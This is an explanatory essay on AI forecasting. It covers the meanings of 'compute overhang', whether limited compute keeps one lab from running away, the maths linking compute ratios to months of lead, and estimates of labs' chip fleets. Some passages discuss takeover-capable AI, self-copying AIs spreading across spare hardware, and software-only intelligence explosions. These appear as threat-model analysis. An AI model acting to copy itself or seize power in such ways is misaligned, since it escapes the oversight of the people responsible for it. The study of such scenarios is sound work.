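# Compute overhang and whether limited compute keeps one AI lab from running away

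## What compute does for an AI lab, and what "compute overhang" means

In AI forecasting, a compute overhang is computing power that already exists and that developers could quickly use for stronger AI once some obstacle is gone. Writers disagree about what the obstacle is, so the phrase has several conflicting meanings. It is part of a wider dispute about whether one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, could get far ahead of the others. Some people argue that none can, because a lab's progress depends on computing power that it cannot obtain fast enough. Others expect that better software could let one lab do so with roughly the chips it already has.

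Compute means the computing power a lab can use, which comes almost entirely from specialised chips in data centres. Labs own or rent chips of many makes and ages, so analysts compare them by converting their capacity to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of a single H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022.

### What a lab does with its compute

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it, over weeks or months, until it predicts text or completes tasks well. The final training run, which produces the model that the lab releases, can occupy a large block of chips for that whole time. Before that run, researchers use compute for experiments with new designs, data mixes and training techniques, usually on smaller models, because they can rarely tell what will work by reasoning alone. Running the released model to answer users, which researchers call serving or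 inference, also takes compute for every answer.

Experiments need chips, so how fast a lab's knowledge grows depends on its supply of chips. In the discussion of an essay by Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, Greenblatt guessed that researchers who improve models would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, once they had adapted to the shortage. He based this on guesses and a few poll answers, so it is only a rough estimate. Tom Davidson, who models the economics of AI research, says the most important experiments may be about as large as a top training run. Top training runs grow as a lab gets more chips, so more chips would not necessarily let it run more of these experiments.

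Serving customers competes with the other two uses of compute, but a lab can't simply stop doing it, because the revenue helps buy the next chips. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) describes how Anthropic struggled with this in the spring of 2026. The company tightened its usage limits, and at least three times its attempts to free up capacity accidentally made Claude Code, its programming tool, perform worse.

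### Effective compute and being months ahead

A lab can also get more out of the chips it has. Software progress is improvement in algorithms, data and methods that gives the same capability for less compute. To combine it with growth in hardware, forecasters use effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the software

Gains from better hardware and better algorithms multiply, and the gains from algorithms can be larger. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, cites an example from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, a benchmark problem in production planning became about 43 million times faster to solve. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

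Greenblatt estimated that, for large language models in the period up to DeepSeek's V3 and the first reasoning models, software progress multiplied effective compute by three to four each year and hardware growth multiplied it by about four. Together, these imply a 12- to 16-fold increase each year. Newman's figure, a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of a given level of capability, is a measure of cost and should not be mixed with growth in effective compute. The formula also treats efficiency as one number that holds at every scale, which is only roughly true. Some improvements help only in large models, and nobody can discover those without the hardware to train large models.

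Suppose a lab trains its best model on 100,000 H100e for 100 days (10 million chip-days) and needs 10 H100e to run one copy. Its researchers then find a method that needs a tenth of the compute both to train and to run a model of the same ability. If the lab spends its usual 10 million chip-days on the new method, its effective compute is ten times higher. If rivals started level with the lab, didn't learn the method, and increased their effective compute 12- to 16-fold a year, they would take ten or eleven months to reach that level.

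That delay is the lab's lead, the number of months its rivals need to match its best model. A lead in months doesn't measure the gap in ability, because the same ten months produce a larger gap when progress is fast. The length of the lead also depends on what counts as a match. Newman notes that people commonly put Chinese models three to six months behind American ones, but he thinks the lag is nearer eight, because Chinese models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work.

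In the example, the lead stays at ten or eleven months if every lab then grows at the same pace. A runaway lead keeps growing, and rivals cannot close it by their own efforts. One good idea is not enough to produce such a lead. The lab's advantage would have to help it find the next idea sooner, or buy chips that its rivals then cannot get.

### One phrase, several meanings

*Taboo "compute overhang"*, a LessWrong post, argues that the term has no agreed definition. Its author had asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. A plurality took it to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition useless because arbitrarily good methods would need very little hardware, so the claim means nothing until someone specifies how good the methods are. The author suggests a better definition, how much the largest training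 runs could quickly grow, but recommends avoiding the term or defining it each time. One reader replied with a list of seven things he used the term for.

Four meanings matter for the question of a runaway lab. They differ in what stands between the existing compute and stronger AI.

### Hardware that waits for software

The oldest meaning of "compute overhang" concerns running AI systems. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the standard definition in *Hardware overhang* (2018), which describes a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software for them. In that situation, as soon as one such system exists, a great many probably will. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful system will be very expensive, and such systems will stay rare for a while.

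The idea goes back at least to a conference talk in Munich in October 2010. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) discussed a popular forecast that inexpensive hardware would match the human brain within a few decades and that human-level AI would follow within another two. Critics mostly attacked the second step, because having fast hardware does not mean knowing how to write the program. Sandberg (2010) built on that criticism in *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post from the day after the talk. He noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suggested that progress might be limited by a series of insights that had to come one after another, so that 10,000 people working for one year could not do what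 1,000 people do in ten.

If that is right, hardware will keep improving beyond what human-level AI needs while the insights are still missing. When someone finds them, there will be enough hardware to run many copies, or very fast ones, and an intelligence explosion (a feedback in which AI systems improve AI systems) could begin abruptly. If hardware is scarce instead, the first human-level AI will run close to the limit of what its makers can afford, with little left over for more copies, and at first the explosion can go only as fast as hardware grows. Sandberg concluded that the transition would probably be gradual if AI came early and sharp if it came late.

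The phrase soon spread. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes a prediction that the first AI would probably run on a computer "several orders of magnitude faster than needed for human level intelligence". In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) called this a computing overhang and imagined AIs copying themselves across the available hardware until they outnumbered people.

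In his book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, Bostrom made the idea part of a general account of how fast machine intelligence would grow. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the book's fourth chapter, gives the rate of change in intelligence as optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance, since a project could then grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. In the fourteenth chapter, as *Superintelligence 27* summarises it, Bostrom infers that faster hardware progress probably means a larger overhang and so a faster intelligence explosion.

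A newer version of the idea doesn't require decades of waiting. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if building an AI takes more compute than running it, the end of training frees a large stock of chips that can run many copies. A reader's comment under an AI Impacts post estimates that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train and could probably run on about 8, so the training chips could have run some 1,250 copies. The same reader expected the mismatch to widen, because a model three times larger takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run.

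In the worked example, the 100,000 H100e that have just finished training the model can run 10,000 copies at 10 H100e each. With the new method, they can run 100,000 copies. The lab's AI workforce grows tenfold without any new chips, as soon as the lab can install the software. The lab gets this gain only to the extent that the chips are free. If its next training run or its paying users already occupy them, each additional copy takes chips away from that work.

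### Training compute that builds up under a cap

A second meaning comes from debates about slowing AI down, where a rule or a decision keeps training runs small. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) defines overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by scaling up training. Chips keep improving and accumulating during the restriction, and when it ends the labs can use them all at once.

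The hard part is estimating how much lost ground labs would recover after a pause. Stein-Perlman sets out two simple models and expects the truth to lie somewhere between them. In the catch-up model, a lab that resumes work returns to the underlying curve of progress. In the other model, progress restarts at its old rate, so a pause sets capability back by the length of the pause. A leading lab that pauses alone therefore keeps its position if catch-up is full, but uses up its lead under the other model.

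One test is how much weaker than GPT-4 a model of the same size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. A very large gap would mean that much of the progress came from what people learned in between, which a stock of chips does not replace. Stein-Perlman thinks full catch-up is unrealistic for reasons like this. A training run of 10^28 operations goes better if the lab did one of 10^27 a year earlier. AI progress also brings in revenue, investors, staff and data that help produce more progress, and a pause cuts these off.

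Suppose a two-year cap holds the imaginary lab's training runs at 10 million chip-days while its hardware keeps growing fourfold a year. When the researchers find their method for making training ten times as efficient, they can use it immediately, because the cap limits only physical compute. After two years, the lab has 16 times as much hardware as it started with. If its training runs grow by the same factor as soon as the cap ends, its effective compute jumps from 10 times the starting level to 160 times. If they instead resume growing at the old rate, that increase happens gradually over the next two years.

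### Room for better algorithms

In a comment under *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a reader suggested using the term for the difference between the compute that people first use to build a system and the compute that more efficient designs would need. He defined it separately for the periods before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Before AGI, there is an overhang if someone could find an algorithm that leads to AGI before labs have scaled training up to the largest size they could quickly reach. After AGI, the overhang is how much the first such system could improve its own software.

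When another reader asked what the gap was between, the commenter corrected himself and called it a gap in intelligence. He meant the difference between how much intelligence the first builders get from a given amount of compute and how much an AGI could get from the same amount after a few rounds of improving the software. This definition is more useful for a lab with a fixed stock of chips, because such a lab would probably use a better algorithm to get a stronger model from the same compute rather than just to save money.

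In the example, the lab used 10 million chip-days on a model that needed only 1 million. It could have used a tenth as much compute from the start if anyone had known how. With the new method, the full 10 million chip-days produce a model that would have needed 100 million under the old one. Once the lab has built that model, this part of the overhang is gone, and any that remains depends on methods no one has found.

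The commenter conceded that his definition was inherently fuzzy, because a lab can count its spare chips but not the algorithms it has yet to discover. Even someone who knew every possible AGI design would not know how long researchers would take to think of the good ones. The human brain is the one indication that there is room for much better algorithms. The *If Anyone Builds It* site compares a person, who runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, with a modern data centre, which draws as much electricity as a small city. The comparison shows that physics permits far more efficient intelligence, though not that anyone is close to finding it.

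### Chip production that could switch to AI

Newman uses "overhang" more broadly, for everything that was already in place when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This included vast amounts of digital text to train on, office work that people did on computers and, most importantly, a semiconductor industry that made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Factories could switch to new chip designs fairly easily, and he estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022. In this sense of overhang, the obstacle is that the factories are busy with other products. Overcoming it takes money, and time to place orders and convert the production lines.

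Greenblatt and Mallen also report that people sometimes call this a hardware overhang. When they wrote, AI took about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips. Moving the rest to AI would have multiplied the supply of AI chips by between six and seven. Further growth would require new factories, which take years to build. Newman thinks the world is already running out of production to shift.

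The tenfold method makes each chip more valuable to the imaginary lab, but it doesn't produce more chips. If AI takes 15% of chip production and the whole industry converts to making AI chips, the combined gain in effective compute is about 67-fold. If AI already takes 60%, the gain is about 17-fold, and nearly all of it comes from the method. The lab would also have to compete with every other buyer for those chips, and getting them would take months or years.

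### Why an overhang is no brake

In all of these meanings, an overhang is potential progress that some obstacle is holding back. It makes a jump easier, because a lab that gets past the obstacle advances faster than the ordinary growth of its hardware would allow. People who expect limited compute to keep the labs close together therefore have to assume that the overhang is small or that the labs have already used it up.

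There is a good argument for this as far as hardware goes. *Superintelligence* leaves open the possibility that a project reaches human-level AI on modest machines and then buys many more. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls this implausible because it would mean researchers had been passing up available gains, when any AI that showed promise would already be running near the limit of the hardware its makers could plausibly get. Members of the *Superintelligence 6* reading group made much the same objection. One thought the overhangs in the chapter were one-off events and had probably been used up already. The scramble for chips that Newman describes in 2026 fits this objection far better than it fits Bostrom's scenario.

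The objection is much weaker for undiscovered algorithms, because nobody can use up gains that haven't been found yet. This was the weak point of an argument that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave in 2023 for moving fast. He argued that if the best AI systems always needed a large share of the world's computers, no breakthrough could suddenly make it possible to run thousands of them, and society would have time to adapt. The reply on the *If Anyone Builds It* site is that an AI that needs much of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find algorithms and chip designs that make a thousand faster ones possible soon afterwards. The site also notes that Altman later sought a dramatic expansion of computing hardware, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to keep the supply fully used.

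An overhang can also speed up every lab without putting any one of them ahead. Factories that switch to making AI chips sell to whoever pays, and lifting a cap that applies to every lab would free them all at the same time. But an overhang can favor a single lab if only that lab can use it, as with secret algorithms or chips that one company already controls.

### The search for overhangs in other technologies

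If overhangs regularly built up and were then suddenly released, the history of technology should contain examples. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) of AI Impacts looked for them, using the sense of "overhang" that concerns a pause. An example had to show a clear trend, a stop, and then unusually fast growth back to the old trend line. The stop had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, while some important input to the technology kept improving. He went through several hundred graphs, mainly from a database of 135 performance curves and a set of 21 case studies, and separately considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again. He summarized the result as no examples found.

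The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war drew industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. In the meantime engineers had developed the jet engine for aircraft, but private buyers could not get one until about 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose very rapidly for two years, but did not quite reach the pre-war trend before progress paused again. Heninger also points out that hardly anyone spent serious money on this contest. Somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner if the record had mattered more.

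The optical fibre curve looked most like an overhang, as capacity stalled and then rose quickly to its former trend. Heninger set it aside because the cause lay within the technology. The step from the third generation of cables to the fourth needed three changes to work at once, while most earlier steps had needed one. Particle accelerators showed a similar pattern, in which progress on existing designs slowed and new designs followed. Prohibition in the United States (1920 to 1933) looked promising because the ban ended completely, but he could find no usable data on the cost of making alcohol before and after it.

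Heninger offers some tentative reasons why overhangs are rare. Temporary bans tend to last or to leave stricter rules behind, as happened after scientists halted work on recombinant DNA in 1974. Investors and skilled people tend to leave a field that has stopped. The input a field relies on may also stop improving if that field was its main customer. AI is one of the main markets for the chips it runs on, whereas racing cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines. Heninger concludes that an overhang after a pause in AI is possible but should not be the default expectation.

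That seems fair for a worldwide pause, though suitable outside interruptions are rare, so the search had few chances to find anything. It applies less well to competition between labs. If one lab stops while its rivals continue, demand for chips does not collapse, and investors and researchers have no reason to leave the field. The cases that Heninger excluded are also more relevant here. Fibre optics stalled because engineers lacked a design, then caught up fully with its earlier trend once they had one. A store of undiscovered algorithms would behave in roughly the same way. However, this is only one case, and progress did not rise above the trend.

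### Compute-limited and software-led progress

A runaway lead depends on whether progress can keep accelerating without more chips. Progress is compute-limited if it cannot speed up much without more compute, and software-led if it can keep speeding up while the lab's compute stays fixed. Greenblatt and Mallen describe the extreme form of software-led progress, a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do more and more of the research and improve the software they run on, so each further improvement comes sooner on the same hardware.

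The tenfold method is compatible with either. If the lab needed a year of large experiments to find it, and the next method with as large a gain will take even larger experiments, the lab gains once and then waits for chips. But if the cheaper AI systems do the work of many additional researchers and find the next method in half the time on the same machines, progress is software-led, at least until something else runs short. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research organisation Epoch AI's argument that if researchers' work and compute are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without the other, the acceleration lasts only until compute becomes the bottleneck.

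Software progress can itself depend on compute, because researchers need compute to run experiments. A commenter on Greenblatt and Mallen's essay disliked the question of how much AI owes to algorithms because it obscures this dependence. Historical growth rates don't show how fast software would improve without more compute, since the other inputs were growing too. In the years when software efficiency rose three- to fourfold annually, hardware also grew about fourfold annually. Greenblatt estimates that the research workforce grew about 1.6-fold a year, after adjusting for lower average quality and the losses from many people working in parallel. No lab has tested what its researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips.

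## The argument that limited compute keeps any one lab from running away

People who expect limited compute to keep the leading labs close in capability rarely spell out every step of their argument. The version below is a reconstruction that combines claims different writers make separately, and the writers named don't necessarily accept all of them.

1. Gains at the frontier, meaning improvements on the best existing models, need compute.
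2. The leading lab has no large reserve of compute that it can switch on quickly.
3. It cannot add compute much faster than its rivals can.
4. Better software cannot make up for the compute it lacks.
5. Its discoveries reach rivals before the advantage from them compounds.

Therefore the leader stays only months ahead.

The premises about reserves and software together amount to the assumption that the leader has no large overhang left, in hardware or in algorithms.

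### Grounds for the premises

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) provide the most direct evidence that frontier gains need compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, relating each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, to its training compute, its release date and the company that made it. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model early in the period and 88% of the performance of the best model at the end. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between those two models, while methods that spread across the industry made training only about 7.5 times more efficient. The researchers conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

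This is good evidence about progress over time, but weaker evidence about what separates two leading labs in the same month, when their compute is much more alike. Company-specific methods also mattered a good deal among smaller models, where some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. The dataset also leaves out a year and a half of later models. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data are probably the reason.

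AI researchers disagree about how firm the limit is. Compute came up as a possible constraint in 11 interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some interviewees saw it as an engineering problem that more building would solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

The claims about reserves and about adding compute depend mostly on how long construction takes. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a lab that needed less than $30 million of compute could rent it with almost no wait. Further growth at the frontier requires new data centres and chip factories, which take years. But the same delays slow a lab that is trying to catch up, and a lab that signed its contracts early may keep its advantage for a long time. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*,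 Newman cites an estimate that OpenAI had contracted for twice as much future data-centre capacity as Anthropic.

Some of the best software improvements only help much at large scale. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by the research group MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) to such improvements. Ho cites the group's experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. A lab limited to small runs would have seen only the smaller gain. Ho warns, however, that the group's experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and that it extrapolated the results to 10^23.

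Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how far such a dependence could go. The usual model takes capability C as the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T. As an extreme alternative, they consider

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab gets more compute. If AI worked this way, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would stall however clever its researchers were. Cunningham and his co-authors present this as an illustration, not an estimate. They also suggest that labs may have found methods suited to ever larger scales because their compute kept growing. This is another reason past progress is a poor guide to what a lab could do without more chips.

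One way ideas reach rivals is through use of the leader's models, and this could matter more as AI does more of the research. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the example of OpenAI using GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A rival could then take the lead by using GPT-8 to train GPT-9, without having paid to develop the two models before it. People who replied to him pointed out that OpenAI could keep its best models for internal use, or limit how much outsiders can run them. Newman describes a similar situation in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's engineers could use its strongest model, Mythos, but outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity work.

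Less knowledge may also spread between labs through departing staff if AIs do more of the research. Human researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs or found new companies. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that AIs doing research presumably won't be tempted to leave.

### How many months an advantage is worth

Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as a rival, and the rival's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. After t years the rival has G^t times what it started with, so it reaches the leader's present level when G^t = R. Solving for t gives the lead:

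lead in years = ln(ratio of effective compute) / ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At the 12-fold yearly growth mentioned earlier (fourfold from hardware and threefold from software), an advantage of 1.5 times is worth ln 1.5 / ln 12, or 0.16 years, which is about two months. A tenfold advantage is worth about 11 months. The table repeats the calculation with software progress of sixfold a year, and then with hardware that has stopped growing for everyone.

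| Leader's advantage in effective compute | Hardware 4x, software 3x a year | Hardware 4x, software 6x a year | Hardware frozen, software 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.0 months | 1.5 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 times | 3.3 months | 2.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 10 times | 11.1 months | 8.7 months | 25.2 months |

Faster software progress shortens every lead in time if all the labs share in it, although the leader's advantage as a ratio stays the same. Ho's best guess is that software progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. With hardware still growing fourfold a year, a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of 13 months at the low end of that range and 5 months at the high end.

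The formula assumes that the ratio between the labs stays constant and that the rival copies nothing from the leader. It also assumes that effective compute alone determines how good a model is, and that effective compute grows smoothly, whereas labs release models in steps. A lab with twice as many chips may not put twice as much compute into its best model, since it could use the extra chips to serve customers.

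The assumption about copying matters most when the labs are far apart in compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. It also estimates, on patchy evidence, that distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) could offset a several-fold compute disadvantage. If distillation cut a tenfold disadvantage to threefold, the lag would fall from 11 months to about five. Newman's estimate for Chinese models overall, about eight months, lies between the two, but these figures are too rough to confirm the formula.

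### Slow progress does not keep the labs close

If frontier gains need compute, the leader has no compute in reserve, and software is no substitute, then there is a limit to how fast the leader can progress. But these three premises don't limit how far ahead it is, because a rival under the same limit, with less compute, will stay behind.

The last column of the table shows that when hardware stops growing for every lab, a tenfold advantage takes over two years to make up instead of 11 months, because the rivals slow down along with the leader. This generously assumes that software keeps improving threefold a year without any new hardware. If software progress also slows because researchers have too few chips for experiments, catching up takes even longer.

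Mertens and colleagues' finding is ambiguous in the same way. If no lab can stay ahead without superior access to compute, a lab that has it may well stay ahead. The more strongly compute determines capability, the more the outcome depends on how compute is distributed among labs.

So the conclusion also assumes that the leader cannot add compute much faster than its rivals. Even small differences matter if they last. Suppose the leader's hardware grows fivefold a year and everyone else's grows fourfold, while all of them use the same software. The ratio of the leader's compute to a rival's then rises by a quarter each year, which adds about a month a year to the lead. The lead grows slowly but never stops growing, and rivals can't reverse it unless they find more chips or better methods.

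A chip shortage doesn't ensure that the labs' supplies grow at the same rate, because buyers with more money can outbid the rest. Cunningham and colleagues include this in their model as an economic feedback loop, in which better AI brings a company revenue, which buys the compute to make still better AI. They consider it self-evident that this loop already operates at individual firms. Newman describes a similar loop at OpenAI and Anthropic, where early success attracted the investment, customers and staff that produced more success, well before AI could do much of their research.

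Equal growth in hardware is not enough either, because the leader could pull away through software. Suppose the leader starts with 1.5 times as much effective compute as its rivals and improves its software sixfold a year, while they improve theirs threefold and copy none of its advances. The ratio of its effective compute to theirs doubles each year and reaches six after two years, by which time its lead has grown from two months to almost nine.

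Copying prevents this. Suppose two labs have equal hardware, software efficiency triples each year, and the rival adopts each of the leader's improvements six months late. The leader's software is then always about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. The rival reaches the leader's current level in less than three months, because its hardware is growing too. But copying reduces only the part of the lead that comes from software. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold if both sides benefit equally from the same improvement.

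The premises about limits on the leader's speed still matter, because a slower leader gives rivals more time to copy. If software efficiency improved 100-fold a year, the same six-month delay would leave the leader with ten times as much effective compute as a rival with equal hardware. The lead would still be less than five months, but Cunningham and his co-authors expect that small differences in technical skill between firms could then become large differences in capability and power.

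Copying can also speed up the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback inside each lab separately from the improvements that pass between labs. In one configuration, the leading lab's feedback is only just strong enough to sustain itself, and the feedback in the other two labs is too weak to do so. Whether improvement accelerates across the group then depends on both the feedback inside each lab and how readily the labs learn from one another. The model shows that the spread of ideas may keep labs close without slowing any of them down. However, several of its main parameters haven't been measured, so it can't show which case is realistic.

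Even if all five premises hold, it does not quite follow that a lab's lead would be limited to months. The premises keep the ratio between the labs' effective compute from growing much, but a ratio that starts out large will stay large, and the same ratio means a longer lead if progress slows. The argument therefore also assumes that the leading labs start out fairly close and that effective compute keeps growing quickly.

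### The case for a sudden jump

Some people reject the argument's first step. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a scenario that people commonly discussed a decade or two ago and that he associates especially with Yudkowsky. In it, a small team builds a system that needs very little compute and improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months.

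If a good enough algorithm would need as little hardware as the comparison with the human brain suggests, then hardware is already plentiful, even if labs struggle to buy more. The labs lack the algorithm, and they won't all find it at the same time. The first to find it can immediately run many copies of the new system and use them to improve its design. Even if rivals have just as many chips, the leader will have improved its system several more times by the time they learn how it works.

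By this formula, a discovery that made a lab's compute 1,000 times as effective would put it almost three years ahead of rivals who continued with the old methods at 12-fold growth a year. The evidence about construction delays doesn't apply here, because the lab isn't trying to build anything.

Greenblatt and Mallen defend a less extreme position. They think AI systems powerful enough to plausibly take over the world could arrive before anyone has used AI to massively expand chip production. They estimate about a 75% chance that this is feasible, assuming that AIs which outperform top human experts arrive before 2040. It could happen through a feedback loop in software, or through a single large advance that makes a series of further improvements easy, somewhat as the reasoning models o1 and o3 did in 2024. They also list the possibility that secrecy or regulation leaves the leader without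 serious competitors, in which case it wouldn't need to be especially fast. Much of their estimate concerns whether AI in general needs more chips, so it is not the chance that one lab runs away from the rest.

One objection is that if a much more powerful approach to AI existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes in *Foom & Doom 1* that when a technology could be extremely profitable, people rarely miss a breakthrough for years and then suddenly make it. But he says it does happen, and his examples include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These examples show that a simple improvement can go unnoticed for a long time, but they are weak evidence about AI, where a great many well-funded people are looking.

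Reasoning models are a better test, since they were a sudden jump in what labs could get from their compute. OpenAI released the first one, o1, but several other labs had their own within months, sometimes trained with several times less compute.

### Labs with more compute take up discoveries first

Those who doubt the sudden-jump scenario also argue that even if a small team finds a much better method, the labs with the most compute may benefit most from it. Newman allows that a startup with a new approach might overtake OpenAI and Anthropic, but thinks it at least as likely that those two labs would manage to adopt the approach themselves.

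Suppose a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up by finding a method that is ten times as efficient. If the leader learns the method and it works equally well at larger scale, the tenfold gap returns once the leader trains a new model with it. If the method works better at larger scale, as the transformer did, the leader ends up even further ahead. To stay level, the small lab would have to obtain many more chips or find another equally good idea before the leader finishes training that model.

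Epoch AI gives several reasons to expect leaders to learn such methods. They follow the academic literature, they can study models that other developers release openly, and they can pay more for researchers. Researchers move from poorer labs to richer ones, particularly from universities into industry, as well as the other way. The richer labs also made many of the most important discoveries themselves. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (regular relationships between compute and performance) and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

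The reply assumes that larger labs have enough time to copy the new method. Epoch supposes a training run takes about three months, and a lab must first work out what the method is. A system that became superintelligent within weeks would be too far ahead to catch before a larger lab had finished copying it. A team that kept its method secret could gain more time, but it would have to do without the customers and investors who might pay for more chips.

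This reply explains why a newcomer with a clever idea probably won't leave the established labs behind, but it applies less well to the lab with the most compute. If that lab has the idea first, rivals who copy it can use it only on a smaller scale. The lab can also run more copies of the best AI systems to speed up its own research. Epoch expects this advantage to grow in the next few years, and thinks it could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

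## How much more compute a leading lab could obtain, and how quickly

Two premises of the argument are that the leading lab has no large reserve of compute it can switch on quickly and that it cannot add compute much faster than its rivals. Labs rarely disclose which chips they have, so testing either premise starts with estimates.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American labs: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's lab, formerly xAI). The counts include chips for research, training and serving, whether a lab rents them or gets them from its parent company. The table gives Epoch's median estimates in H100e and, for 2025, the range Epoch thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The last column gives the ratio of the two medians.

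| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0x |
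| SpaceXAI | 0.20 million | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0x |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, OpenAI's median advantage over Anthropic (about 1.5 times) equals just under two months of growth, and its advantage over SpaceXAI (2.8 times) equals about five months.

### Where the estimates come from

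OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how many chips the added power could run, assuming that OpenAI added chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, and converts the result to H100e. This method gives 1.74 million H100e. A second estimate, based on typical rental prices and the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

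The figure for Anthropic relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. The researchers assumed that about half of this power ran Trainium2, an Amazon chip that does less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest. Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet, since its cloud bill in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or a burst of growth late in the year could explain the difference. The estimate for the end of 2024 is based on spending rather than power, so the 5.7-fold growth in the table may partly reflect the change of method.

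For Google DeepMind the researchers began with everything Google owned, about 4.98 million H100e, and assumed that 69% of it was up and running. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. The researchers guessed that DeepMind's research and models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half:

(0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

This gives DeepMind 1.58 million of the 3.42 million H100e in operation. Meta's chips are divided in a similar way between its frontier lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, a split the source describes as "pretty rough". SpaceXAI's number is the most reliable, because SpaceX has stated how many chips are in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, its two data centres near Memphis.

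Most of the evidence for 2026 is about spending. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

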